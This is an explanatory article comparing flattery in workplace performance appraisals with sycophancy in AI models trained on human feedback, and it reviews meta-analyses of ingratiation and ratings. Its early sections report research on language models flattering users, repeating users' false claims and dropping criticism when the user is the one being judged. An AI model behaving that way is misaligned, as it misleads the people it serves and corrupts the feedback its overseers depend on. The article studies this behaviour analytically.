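# Ingratiation in Workplace Performance Appraisals and Reward Inflation in AI Trained on Human Feedback

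## How employees and AI models come to be rated by people

Ingratiation is behaviour meant to make another person like you, mainly flattery, expressing agreement and doing favours. Organisational psychologists have long studied it in performance appraisals, the periodic reviews in which supervisors score employees' work. In a typical case, an employee tells her supervisor a week before her annual review that he handled a difficult client very well. He may score her a little higher for the compliment, even though it did nothing to improve her work that year.

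Something similar can happen when people rate AI models. A student pastes a weak essay into a chatbot and asks for comments. The chatbot calls the essay insightful and suggests two small changes, and the student clicks thumbs-up. If the developer later trains the chatbot's language model on such clicks, the model is rewarded for the praise even though its advice was poor. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define it as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when that stance conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. They note that some researchers also include giving more praise than the content merits.

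### What counts as ingratiation

The social psychologist Edward Jones laid the foundations of the subject in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. He described ingratiation as a class of strategic behaviours "illicitly designed" to influence how attractive another person finds one's qualities. In his account, people usually want to be liked because it helps them get something else, such as a raise, a grade or a loan. Since those who control such things tend to have higher status, the typical case is a subordinate flattering a superior.

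Whether an act is ingratiation depends on its motive. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Roos Vonk gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation if you mean to borrow the friend's car afterwards but not if you are just being helpful. The motive need not be a conscious plan. Vonk writes that people often ingratiate themselves without noticing, and that the target (the person whose liking they seek) often fails to notice too, because flattery is pleasant to believe. An outside observer notices much faster.

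Later researchers sorted the behaviour into tactics. *Situational and Dispositional Factors as Antecedents of Ingratiatory Behaviors in Organizational Settings* (Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton, 2004) uses four that go back to Jones. One is other-enhancement, which mostly means flattery, such as "Nobody else could have closed that deal." Another is opinion conformity, which means voicing agreement, as when an employee who privately doubts a reorganisation tells the manager who designed it that it was overdue. A third is favour rendering, which means doing something the job does not require, such as staying late to finish the supervisor's slides. It works partly because people feel they owe a favour in return.

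The fourth tactic, self-promotion, doesn't fit neatly with the others. An employee who makes sure her supervisor hears about a contract she won wants to look competent, whereas a flatterer wants to be liked. Some researchers count self-promotion as ingratiation, while others treat it as a separate kind of impression management, the broader category that covers every attempt to control how others see you. Separating it makes sense because a supervisor learns something about an employee's performance from a real contract but not from a compliment. The tactics also seem to have different roots. In a sample of 136 full-time employees, Kacmar and colleagues found that each tactic was associated with its own set of circumstances and personality traits.

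Two of these tactics have recognisable counterparts in language models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user directly. Agreement has received most of the attention, according to *BASIL* (2025), a paper on measuring sycophancy, probably because confirming a wrong judgment can spread misinformation. Favours have no clear counterpart because doing what the user asks is already the model's job.

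### How a supervisor arrives at a rating

In a conventional appraisal, one supervisor observes an employee over a year, collects other people's reports, weighs it all and turns it into a score, usually with little or no training. That description comes from *Background to the Debate (Pulakos)*, the published version of a 2015 debate among specialists on whether companies should keep performance ratings. Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane, who argued for scrapping them, thought the task nearly impossible to do well. Adler, Campion and Grubb, on the other side, conceded that it is hard but replied that managers will judge their staff with or without an appraisal form.

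Ratings affect employees' pay, promotions and dismissals. The debaters cite a 2013 survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 89% of companies linked pay decisions to ratings. Supervisors have reasons to rate generously even when no one flatters them. A high score gets the employee a reward, keeps relations pleasant and makes the supervisor's own team look good, and few organisations reward accuracy or penalise inflated scores. Supervisors are therefore inclined to rate employees higher than their performance warrants, a tendency called leniency, even before an employee compliments them.

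### How labelers' choices train a model

Labelers are people who rate or compare AI outputs to produce training data. Their judgments are used to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Lambert (2025) describes this recipe in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as follows.

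1. The developer trains a language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text.
2. Labelers read a prompt with two or more candidate replies and record which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second model that reads any reply and returns a single number.
3. The first model generates many new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

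The link between choices and scores in the second step is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives reply A the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If replies A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that labelers will choose each half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labelers' recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula includes no measure of quality, so if labelers choose the more flattering of two replies 73% of the time, for whatever reason, the best-fitting scores put that reply about one point ahead.

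Feedback also comes from ordinary users, who click thumbs-up buttons or choose between two replies. Lambert notes that some companies train on this feedback, while others only use it to compare models. AI systems now supply some of the preference labels too, and for mathematics or code, developers can often reward the model for passing an automatic check. Flattery doesn't help a model pass such a check, so the parallel with the workplace applies only where a person's preference, or a model's imitation of it, determines the score.

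### What goes into a rating

A simple way to think about any such score is to split it into four parts:

rating = actual performance + effect of liking + the rater's general leniency + error.

Suppose an employee's work deserves 3.4 on a five-point scale. Her supervisor likes her, which adds 0.3. He is generous with everyone, which adds 0.4, and he has forgotten one of her successes, which takes off 0.1. She gets a 4.0, which is all that anyone sees. *Background to the Debate (Pulakos)* includes an example from opponents of ratings, in which one manager gives 4s and 5s and another gives 2s and 3s. The first may be lenient, the second may be severe, or the first may have better staff, and there may be no way to find out which.

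The effect of liking on ratings is especially hard to isolate because supervisors presumably come to like people partly for doing good work. The raw correlation between the two will therefore overstate the bias. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that hold performance fixed and vary only how pleasant the person is.

The parts of a rating also behave differently when someone compares or averages ratings. Comparing two replies cancels a labeler's general leniency, which adds the same amount to both, but it doesn't cancel liking, since one reply may please the labeler more than the other. Averaging more labels reduces error, because labelers' mistakes in opposite directions offset each other, but it doesn't remove a shared liking for agreeable replies. If a thousand labelers each add 0.3 for praise, the average still includes that 0.3.

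Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same argument about a different influence, the stress that labelers may work under. They point out that a preference label records one person's comparison under particular conditions, so it measures the quality of a reply only indirectly. Influences that are independent and centred on the true preference average out as the data grow, but a persistent bias in one direction carries through into the reward model. They present the effect of stress as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no measurements of its size. The statistical point applies to liking as much as to stress.

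In this reference, *reward inflation* means a rise in the rating or reward without a matching rise in the quality it should measure. In terms of the four parts, the total rises but actual performance does not. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses the same phrase for a technical fault in which a reward model's scores rise during its own training without it getting better at telling good replies from bad ones. Leniency and liking can both inflate a score. Leniency raises everyone's score without changing the ranking, whereas liking changes which employee or reply ranks highest, and therefore who gets the raise or which kind of reply the training reinforces.

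### How far the comparison goes

| Workplace | Model training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | AI model | An employee has something to gain and may know it |
| Supervisor | Labeler, or a user giving feedback | A hired labeler may be judging a reply to someone else |
| Appraisal | Preference label or thumbs-up | An appraisal covers months of work, a label one reply or conversation |
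| Pay and promotion | Training update | Pay goes to the employee, while an update alters the model itself |

The table presents the hypothesis that labelers, like supervisors, score what pleases them higher than its quality deserves, and that a model trained on their scores becomes more pleasing without becoming better. Either part could be false. Labelers might notice flattery and mark it down. Agreeable replies might also win because they are clearer or kinder in ways that readers are right to value. Whether training amplifies any bias in the labels depends on how the reward relates to the replies the model already tends to give.

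The most common objection to the comparison concerns intent. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the word sycophancy historically implied calculated insincerity for personal gain, and so assumed a human agent with motives. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) likewise contrast deliberate human manoeuvring with sycophancy in models, which they describe as a by-product of training data and objectives. They add that a model mostly agrees with views the user has already revealed, whereas a skilled human flatterer creates opportunities to flatter, and that few people other than the user see a chatbot's flattery.

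These differences are real, but the difference in intent matters less than it first appears. If Vonk is right that people often ingratiate themselves unawares, ingratiation does not require deliberate calculation even in humans. The hypothesis is also mainly about raters. A supervisor cannot see an employee's motives and a labeler cannot see a model's inner workings, so both react to behaviour. Du and colleagues find that raters respond similarly in the two cases, citing studies in which flattery from a computer made people feel good and rate it more highly, even when they knew the feedback was insincere.

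Different kinds of agreeableness in a model can be hard to tell apart from its text alone. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to agree with users out of warmth, to avoid conflict, or to win approval. They call the last "strategic ingratiation", after Jones, without claiming that the model works as people do. A simple classifier could tell the three modes apart perfectly from the model's internal activity. A judge given only the text was right 57.8% of the time, although flattery made the approval-seeking mode the easiest to spot.

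The second row of the table has a more troublesome mismatch. The student who rates comments on her own essay is the target of the praise, while a paid labeler who compares two replies to a stranger's essay is closer to an observer, and observers are more likely to notice ingratiation. But labelers often write the prompts themselves, because conversations of several turns are hard to collect otherwise, and this makes them targets again. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the replies, because of concerns about sycophancy.

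Flattery is also harder to separate from performance when the rater is judging a model. An employee's compliments are separate from her sales figures, so a careful supervisor could set them aside, but a model's praise is part of the work being rated. When a user asks for an assessment of an essay and the model wrongly calls it insightful, that sentence is both the flattery and the assessment.

Models do at least behave in a way that fits Jones's picture of someone who says one thing in private and another to the person concerned. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on each post as a story about a narrator, then answered the same text as a message from a user. In one post, a juror had recognised the defendant as a bully from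 college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when it judged the narrator, but told the user only that it might have been beneficial to disclose the connection. Between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of each model's critical verdicts disappeared when the text came from a user, and models rarely shifted in the opposite direction.

Some of that gap may have arisen because only the first prompt asked for an evaluation, and a reply that took no position counted as not finding fault. The experiment establishes the behaviour but does not show whether it came from training on human ratings.

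### Reading the numbers

Research on appraisals relies on statistics such as the correlation, r, which measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If ingratiation and ratings correlate at .20, ingratiation accounts for 4% of the variation in ratings (.20 squared). If both also follow the usual bell curve, about 56 in 100 employees who ingratiate more than average will have above-average ratings, compared with 50 by chance.

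Experiments more often report d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If flattering employees average 3.9, the others average 3.5, and the standard deviation is 0.8, d is 0.5. With two groups of equal size, an r of .20 corresponds to a d of about 0.4.

Reliability measures how consistent a measurement is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ratings, the important kind is interrater reliability, which is how closely two people agree when they rate the same employee or the same reply. *Background to the Debate (Pulakos)* puts the correlation between separate raters of job performance in the .50s, which is low for a measure that decides people's pay. Inconsistent measurement makes a real relation look weaker than it is, so researchers often report a corrected correlation, ρ, beside the observed one, r. To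 correct for the ratings alone, they divide r by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of .50, an observed correlation of .20 becomes .28. The correction deals only with inconsistency, not with bias that raters share. If an employee has charmed two supervisors, they will agree about her, and their agreement will count as reliability.

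## What the pooled studies found about ingratiation and ratings

Individual studies of ingratiation at work often disagree, so the best estimates of its effect come from meta-analyses. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger ones. Researchers also use it to look for moderators, which are features of the studies associated with stronger or weaker effects. Five meta-analyses published between 1996 and 2017 are relevant to ratings at work, and all five found a positive average relation. Those that report a correlation with job performance ratings put it between .15 and .23. The five meta-analyses agree much less about how much the effect varies between workplaces and whether it is stronger in laboratories or in real jobs.

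### Ingratiation raises liking more than ratings

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996), the earliest of the five, found a small positive effect of ingratiation on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking. One would expect this difference if flattery works by making people likeable, because a compliment affects liking directly, while a rating also depends on other things, such as sales figures.

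Gordon pooled 69 studies, according to *Political Skills which Increase Income*, a forum article for people who want to earn more to give more to charity. The article lists the average effect of each tactic as d, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The last column below converts each d to a correlation, assuming the groups were of equal size.

| Tactic | d | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
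| Other-enhancement (flattery) | 0.31 | .15 |
| Opinion conformity (voiced agreement) | 0.23 | .11 |
| Self-presentation | 0.15 | .07 |
| Several tactics together, or the participant's own choice | 0.10 | .05 |
| Favour rendering | 0.05 | .02 |

The article does not separate effects on liking from effects on evaluations. Since Gordon found that ingratiation affects liking more than evaluations, it probably affects performance ratings less than these figures suggest.

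Favours are surprisingly ineffective at raising ratings, given that people are supposed to feel they owe something in return. This may be because a person can repay a favour in many ways other than a higher rating.

Self-presentation covers several tactics, whose effects varied widely around the average of 0.15. Modesty had an effect of 0.77 and apologising for poor performance 0.59, both well above flattery. Self-promotion had an effect of −0.17, so people who praised their own abilities made a slightly worse impression than people who did not. Friendly body language and the use of people's names, which the article groups together, had an effect of −0.14.

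Several moderators changed the size of the effect. The most important here is transparency, meaning how obvious the ingratiation is. Flattery works less well when the target sees through it, but according to the forum article it still has some effect, because people generally enjoy a compliment even when they can see its purpose. Flattery was the most effective tactic whoever the target was, but its lead was greatest when a subordinate used it on a superior. Between equals, agreement worked nearly as well. Gordon also found that the effect varied with the gender of the person judging and with whether that person was the target or an observer.

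The last moderator is the setting. In the abstract of the 1996 meta-analysis, Gordon says only that the setting made a difference. All three later meta-analyses that compare laboratory and field studies found a positive average effect in the field. According to the forum article, Gordon found much larger effects in the laboratory and a negative average in the field, which would mean that flattering a real supervisor tends to backfire. The later results make this doubtful. The article also gives no figure for the field average, and it gives the number of studies in a later review as 23, when it was 31. A negative average in 1996 is still possible, because Gordon counted self-promotion as ingratiation, and enough field studies of self-promotion could have pulled the average below zero.

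A reader of the article suggested that flattery might work only at first, on strangers in a brief experiment, and fail on colleagues who have time to notice it. The article's author doubted this, replying that in Gordon's analysis the setting did not predict the size of the effect once the transparency of the flattery was taken into account. But that result fits the reader's suggestion well. If colleagues see through flattery more easily than strangers do, the effect would be weaker in a real workplace because the flattery is more transparent there.

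### Interviewers, supervisors and pay

In *Influence Tactics and Work Outcomes*, Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) looked specifically at success at work. They pooled 98 correlations from 37 samples in 31 studies. The correlations covered six ways of influencing people, with self-promotion counted separately from ingratiation.

The observed correlation between ingratiation and supervisors' performance ratings was .17, based on 20 correlations and 2,299 people. It was .41 for interviewers' ratings of job applicants and .09 for pay and promotion. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .17 means that about 55 in 100 employees who ingratiate more than average get above-average ratings. The corresponding figures are about 63 in 100 for interviews and 53 in 100 for pay and promotion.

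A correlation of .17 is small, but it can matter when only the highest-rated employees are rewarded. If a company pays a bonus to the top-rated 10% of its staff, an employee with average ingratiation has slightly under a 10% chance of getting it. One who ingratiates more than about five-sixths of her colleagues do has a 13% chance. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, the expected difference between their ratings is only 0.14 of a point.

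Interviewers are probably easier to charm than supervisors because they have little other information to judge by. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, point out that an interviewer meets a stranger briefly, while a supervisor has watched the employee work and can check an impression against that record. It is also easier to maintain a good impression for an hour than for a year. A labeler who reads one reply from an AI model is more like an interviewer than a supervisor in these ways, but the labeler can see the finished work, while an interviewer has only the applicant's account of it.

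The weak relation with pay and promotion is not very surprising, since budgets, seniority and vacancies also affect both. Ng and colleagues found a much larger correlation in a 2005 meta-analysis, which the forum article also describes. Across more than 200 studies of career success, political knowledge and skill correlated .29 with salary, the same as education did. But that measure is much broader than ingratiation. Some of the studies asked employees whether they knew who the most influential people in their organisation were, which they could know without flattering anyone.

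According to the forum article, rationality (arguing for a request with facts and logic) had the strongest overall correlation with work outcomes in Higgins's review, at .26, followed by ingratiation at .23. The correlations were close to zero for the other four tactics, which were appealing to someone higher up, self-promotion, assertiveness, and exchange (openly offering something in return).

Self-promotion's overall correlation was .01, but employees who promoted themselves more got lower ratings from their supervisors. Peck and Levashina suggest that supervisors already have a view of how competent an employee is, so boasting adds little and can look false or arrogant if it clashes with that view. In their own data, self-focused tactics had a corrected correlation of .18 with job performance ratings, but the confidence interval included zero (−.04 to .39). Those tactics also include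 more than boasting, such as setting an example of dedication, appearing needy and intimidating people. Neither review provides much evidence that employees can raise their ratings by promoting themselves to their supervisors.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Higgins and colleagues also report a corrected correlation of .26 between ingratiation and supervisors' ratings, half as large again as the observed .17. The correction allows for inconsistency in both measurements. The measures of ingratiation had a reliability of about .71, and Higgins and colleagues took the interrater reliability of supervisors' ratings to be .52. Correcting for both means dividing by the square root of their product:

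ρ = .17 / √(.71 × .52) = .17 / .61 ≈ .28.

Most of the increase comes from correcting the ratings. Correcting only the ratings would give .24, and correcting only the ingratiation measures would give .20.

The result of .28 is slightly higher than the published .26 because Higgins and colleagues corrected each study separately before averaging, which can give a different result from correcting the average. For example, two equally large studies might have observed correlations of .10 and .24, averaging .17, and ingratiation measures with reliabilities of .60 and .82, averaging .71. Corrected separately, the correlations become .18 and .37, with an average of about .27. This is lower than .28 because the larger proportional correction applies to the smaller correlation.

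The .26 depends on the formula's assumption that every difference between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee is random error, unrelated to ingratiation. But suppose an employee flatters only her own manager. Her manager's rating goes up, while a second manager's rating of her would stay the same. The formula counts the gap between the two ratings as unreliability and scales up the correlation as if that gap had hidden part of ingratiation's effect, even though her flattery produced the gap.

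To the extent that ingratiation influences only the supervisor it targets, .26 overstates its relation to the part of a rating that other supervisors would share. The observed .17 describes its relation to the scores employees actually receive, which determine their pay, so .17 is the safer figure for judging how much ingratiation might inflate an actual rating.

### An average that hides large differences

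Higgins and colleagues give two seemingly contradictory ranges around the .26. The confidence interval runs from .21 to .31, while the credibility interval runs from −.33 to .85, which covers cases ranging from flattery that substantially lowers ratings to flattery that almost determines them.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a review has estimated the average correlation, while a credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies from one situation to another, after allowing for chance differences between samples. The estimate of the average can be precise even when the correlations differ enormously. For example, a large survey could establish the average January temperature across the world's cities to within a degree, but that average would be little help in predicting the temperature in any one of them.

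The width of the credibility interval suggests that ingratiation goes with lower ratings in a sizeable minority of workplaces, even though the average correlation is positive. If the true correlations follow a bell curve and the interval contains 95% of them, their standard deviation is about .30 and roughly one in five is negative. If the interval contains only 80% of them, the standard deviation is about .46 and about three in ten are negative.

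Such large differences also make the narrow confidence interval hard to accept. With 20 correlations and a standard deviation of .30 between situations, the average should be uncertain by about .13 in either direction, giving a range from .13 to .39. The published margin of .05 is closer to what one would get by counting the 2,299 people and ignoring how much their workplaces differed. If the standard deviation is .30, even the wider range excludes zero, so the conclusion that the average is positive still holds.

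### Why the first two reviews disagree

Gordon called the effect on evaluations small. Higgins and colleagues arrived at a larger figure and gave three reasons for preferring their own method.

One criticism is that Gordon used a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that every study measures the same true effect and that results differ only by chance. If the true effect varies, as Higgins's credibility interval strongly suggests, this assumption makes the average look more certain than it is and makes too many moderators look statistically significant. The criticism is fair for Gordon's list of moderators, especially those that rest on few studies. It matters less for the average itself, which a different method would change only by weighting the studies differently. Higgins's narrow confidence interval seems open to much the same criticism.

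Higgins and colleagues also objected that Gordon had not corrected for measurement error. This correction always makes an estimate larger, so it explains some of the gap between the two reviews. Comparing the uncorrected figures better shows how much ingratiation changes the ratings people actually receive. The objection also matters less for experiments, because when the experimenter assigns some participants to flatter, flattery doesn't have to be measured with a questionnaire, and only the unreliability of the rating needs correcting.

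Their third point was that Gordon had included self-promotion. This matters a great deal because self-promotion had a negative effect in Gordon's data, so including it lowers the average. It also went with lower supervisors' ratings in their own data. If the forum article's figures are right, removing self-promotion leaves flattery at the equivalent of r = .15 and agreement at .11, compared with Higgins's observed .17 for ingratiation and supervisors' ratings. The comparison is rough because Gordon's figures mix different outcomes, but the two reviews' results are fairly close once self-promotion is excluded.

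None of the three criticisms undermines Gordon's finding that ingratiation has a larger effect on liking than on evaluations. Gordon treated both outcomes the same way, so the choice of method cannot easily explain the difference. Unreliable measurement could explain part of it if the studies measured evaluations less consistently than liking. But if the two effects were actually equal, the evaluation measures would have to be only a quarter as reliable as the liking measures for the effect on evaluations to look half as large.

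### Later reviews and one very large sample

In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009) pooled studies of every kind of impression management, including self-promotion. Peck and Levashina report that impression management in this analysis correlated .47 with interview ratings and .15 with job performance ratings. Higgins and colleagues had found the same pattern, with a large effect on strangers and a small one on supervisors.

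Peck and Levashina's own meta-analysis seems to reverse it. They included 18 articles published between 1990 and 2015 and separated self-focused tactics from other-focused ones, which are mainly ingratiation but also include bargaining and appeals to higher authority. Other-focused tactics had a corrected correlation of .25 with job performance ratings and .17 with interview ratings. The job performance figure looks like strong confirmation of Higgins's .26, since it is based on 4,113 people and has a confidence interval of only .23 to .28.

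But it comes from only four samples, and one of them appears to account for 91% of the people. When Peck and Levashina include only ratings given by the target of the tactics, three samples remain, with 388 people in total. The excluded sample must therefore contain 3,725 people. The observed correlation is .23 across all four samples and .15 across the remaining three, so it must be between .23 and .24 in the excluded sample.

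The large sample may well be Higgins's 2003 meta-analysis. Peck and Levashina mark 18 works in their reference list, the same number as the articles they included, and Higgins's review is one of them. The forum article gives that review's overall correlation for ingratiation as .23. If Peck and Levashina did enter that result as one sample, their .25 largely repeats Higgins's finding and is not independent support for it.

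This would also explain why Peck and Levashina's 80% credibility interval, .23 to .28, is so much narrower than Higgins's. Averaging would have removed the differences between workplaces before their analysis began.

The three smaller samples are more informative, although some of them may also have been in Higgins's review. Their observed correlation is .15, close to Higgins's .17 for supervisors' ratings. Their corrected correlation is .28, with a confidence interval of .21 to .35.

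The apparent reversal between interviews and job performance is also doubtful. When interviewers were themselves the target of other-focused tactics, the observed correlation was .15, the same as for job performance ratings in the three smaller samples. The remaining difference between the two settings comes from the corrections.

It is unclear why interview effects are so much smaller here than in Higgins's review. The type of interview may be part of the reason. Peck and Levashina note that a 2014 review of structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, found a correlation of only .13 for other-focused tactics. They also searched only nine journals for the phrase "impression management", so they could easily have missed studies that called the same behaviour ingratiation or influence.

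### Laboratory and field

The reviews also disagree about which setting ingratiation works better in. The figures below are each review's correlations for the two settings, using observed values for Peck and Levashina.

| Review | Behaviour | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Ingratiation, all work outcomes | .33 | .21 |
| Barrick and colleagues | All impression management, interviews | .30 | .36 |
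| Peck and Levashina | Other-focused tactics, interviews | .12 | .15 |

Higgins and colleagues found that ingratiation had a clearly larger effect in laboratory studies than in field studies. Barrick and colleagues and Peck and Levashina found a slightly larger effect in the field, but Barrick and colleagues judged their difference insignificant, and the confidence intervals in Peck and Levashina's comparison overlap heavily. Part of the gap that Higgins and colleagues found may come from what the studies measured. Peck and Levashina observe that the outcomes in Higgins's analysis often combined interview ratings, performance ratings and measures such as pay. Ingratiation hardly affects pay, so if more of the field studies measured pay, that alone would lower the field average.

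Peck and Levashina expected larger effects in the laboratory than in the field. They reasoned that a participant who pretends to hire someone never has to work with that person or answer for the choice, and may assume that every detail in the experiment is relevant, including charm. The results for self-focused tactics matched this prediction, with corrected correlations of .28 in the laboratory and .16 in the field.

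A study's participants may matter more than its setting. In interviews, impression management had a corrected correlation with ratings of .36 among people already in the labour market but only .15 among students, though both groups reported using it about equally often. Peck and Levashina infer that it may be a learned skill. If so, experiments with students could underestimate how much practised flattery raises ratings.

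Laboratory and field results for job performance ratings can barely be compared, because Peck and Levashina found only one laboratory sample, of 87 people. That sample concerned self-focused tactics, so all their evidence on ingratiation and job performance comes from field studies.

The broadest of the five reviews, *How do I get my way?* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2017), pooled 49 samples with 8,987 people and compared eleven influence tactics. Ingratiation was one of six tactics associated, on average, with better outcomes for both tasks and relationships, while pressure was associated with worse ones.

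Lee and colleagues then checked whether each result held when conditions varied, including the direction of influence, how researchers measured the tactic, the setting, and whether people used one tactic or several. Only rational persuasion kept a stable positive relation throughout. Ingratiation's benefit depended on the circumstances, as one would expect from Higgins's wide credibility interval.

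One of those conditions was whether the information about tactics and outcomes came from independent sources. When one person supplies both, the correlation may be partly an artefact. A supervisor who thinks well of an employee may describe her in a questionnaire as both friendly and a strong performer, and the two answers will correlate even if she has never complimented him.

### What a correlation leaves open

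The most serious limit on Higgins's estimate is that 29 of the 31 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured ingratiation and its outcomes at a single point in time. A correlation from such a study does not show that anyone received an undeserved rating.

Flattery may have raised the rating. The rating may also have led to the flattery, if an employee who has just had a good review feels warmly towards her supervisor and tells him so. Or a third factor could produce both. For example, a sociable employee may give more compliments and also get more help from colleagues, which improves her work. Her higher rating would then reflect her actual performance rather than inflation.

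The bias could also be larger than the correlation suggests. If struggling employees flatter their supervisors the most, hoping to make up for poor work, their low performance will pull the correlation down. Flattery might then raise their ratings considerably but still correlate only weakly with ratings across the whole staff.

Pooling more studies of the same kind would not show which of these explanations is correct, because each study is consistent with all of them. Telling them apart requires experiments or studies that follow the same employees over time.

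## Experiments and field studies on why ingratiation works and when it fails

Ingratiation is usually thought to raise ratings by changing how the supervisor feels about the employee. An employee compliments her supervisor and backs him up in meetings. He comes to like her and see her as similar to himself, so he rates her higher than he otherwise would. The management researcher Sandy Wayne and her co-authors tested this sequence in studies published in 1990, 1995 and 1997. They found support for it each time, but only their first experiment controlled how well the employees performed.

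### From compliment to rating

Compliments mainly make a manager like an employee, while agreement can also make her seem similar to him. If she defends his reorganisation, he may conclude that she thinks like him and therefore has good judgment. Either reaction could raise her score. He might remember her successes more easily than her mistakes, blame a missed deadline on bad luck, or want to help her.

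If ingratiation affects ratings only through liking, the size of its effect is the product of two links:

effect on rating = (effect of ingratiation on liking) × (effect of liking on rating).

Suppose one standard deviation of ingratiation adds 0.4 standard deviations of liking, and one standard deviation of liking adds 0.4 standard deviations to the rating. Ingratiation then raises the rating by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 standard deviations, close to the correlation of .17 that Higgins and colleagues observed. Two fairly strong effects combine to produce a weak one, which may be why Gordon found that ingratiation raises liking more than it raises evaluations.

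Wayne and Gerald Ferris began in 1990 with an experiment on 96 undergraduates. Each student dealt with a subordinate, then rated the subordinate's performance and likeability and the quality of their working relationship. The subordinate used either a lot of impression management or little, and worked at a high, average or low level of competence. Because the experimenters set the level of competence, a flattering subordinate did no better work than an unflattering one at the same level. The results gave some support to the idea that impression management raises ratings by making supervisors like the subordinate more, as did a companion study of employees and their real supervisors. Peck and Levashina cite Wayne and Ferris for the finding that self-promotion had a negligible effect on how much supervisors liked an employee.

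The experiment was too small to measure the bias precisely. If half the students met a subordinate who used a lot of impression management, the difference between the two halves has a margin of error of about 0.4 standard deviations. Higgins's correlation of .17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed that effect. The students also had no history with the subordinate and no reason to worry about the consequences of a generous score.

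In *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, Wayne and Liden (1995) studied real supervisors and their subordinates. They measured impression management, liking and perceived similarity six weeks after each pair began working together, and performance ratings after six months. Impression management had a significant indirect effect on the ratings.

A good rating at six months cannot have caused an employee to flatter her supervisor at six weeks. But a supervisor can learn a lot about someone's work in six weeks, so early good performance might have produced both the liking and the later rating. Wayne and Liden also measured the tactics and the liking at the same point, so it is unclear which came first. An employee may find it easier to compliment a supervisor who already likes her.

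Wayne and colleagues (1997) studied 247 subordinates and their managers. According to Peck and Levashina's summary, other-focused tactics made managers like subordinates more and see them as more similar to themselves, which led to higher ratings. Liking also predicted supervisors' judgments of who was ready for promotion in *Influence and promotability*, a study of 136 retail employees.

The larger samples make the correlations more precise, but they do not rule out competence as the common cause. If competence correlates .30 with ingratiation, perhaps because confident employees compliment more freely, and .60 with ratings, then by the multiplication above, competence alone will produce a correlation of .30 × .60 = .18 between ingratiation and ratings. That is about the figure Higgins found, and it would appear even if no supervisor had ever raised a rating because of a compliment.

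### Biased ratings or better performance

Experiments that hold performance fixed avoid this problem, but extra points for the flatterer count as error only if the experimenter's measure of performance covers everything a rating should. A supervisor might object that a pleasant employee is a better employee, because colleagues ask her for help sooner and customers come back. If that is true, the students in Wayne and Ferris's experiment were right to rate the friendlier subordinate's performance higher.

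Some appraisals explicitly rate this kind of behaviour. In *The moderating role of subordinate political skill on supervisors' impressions of subordinate ingratiation*, by Treadway, Ferris and colleagues (2007), supervisors rated retail employees on "interpersonal facilitation". Larsen's *To Be Well-liked* describes this as supporting and encouraging coworkers and helping people get along. Peck and Levashina leave open whether impression management in interviews contaminates the rating or is relevant to the job. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* (2026) treats ingratiation as strategic but not necessarily deceptive or insincere.

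How much of the extra rating is an error therefore depends on who benefits from the behaviour and what the appraisal form asks. Encouraging coworkers helps the whole team, while complimenting only the manager mostly helps the employee who does it. An employee who is pleasant to everyone deserves a higher score only on the items where pleasantness matters. If her supervisor also scores the accuracy of her invoices higher because he likes her, that increase is an error. A single overall score doesn't separate the deserved increase from the error, and most of the correlations in the meta-analyses come from such scores or from averages of several scores.

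One way to test the two explanations is to ask a bystander who saw the same behaviour. If ingratiation demonstrates real social skill, the bystander should give the employee credit too. If it works by making the supervisor feel good about himself, the bystander should be much less impressed.

### Why targets believe flattery that bystanders doubt

Researchers can compare targets of flattery with observers by flattering some participants and having others watch the same exchange. Both groups see the same behaviour, so any difference in their judgments must come from whether they were flattered or watching. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Roos Vonk attributes the difference to targets' wish to think well of themselves, which gives them a reason to believe that a flatterer is sincere and perceptive. According to Cavazza and Guidetti's account of Vonk's argument in *Captatio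 Benevolentiae*, observers gain nothing from believing this, so they doubt that the flatterer is sincere and judge them less favourably than targets do.

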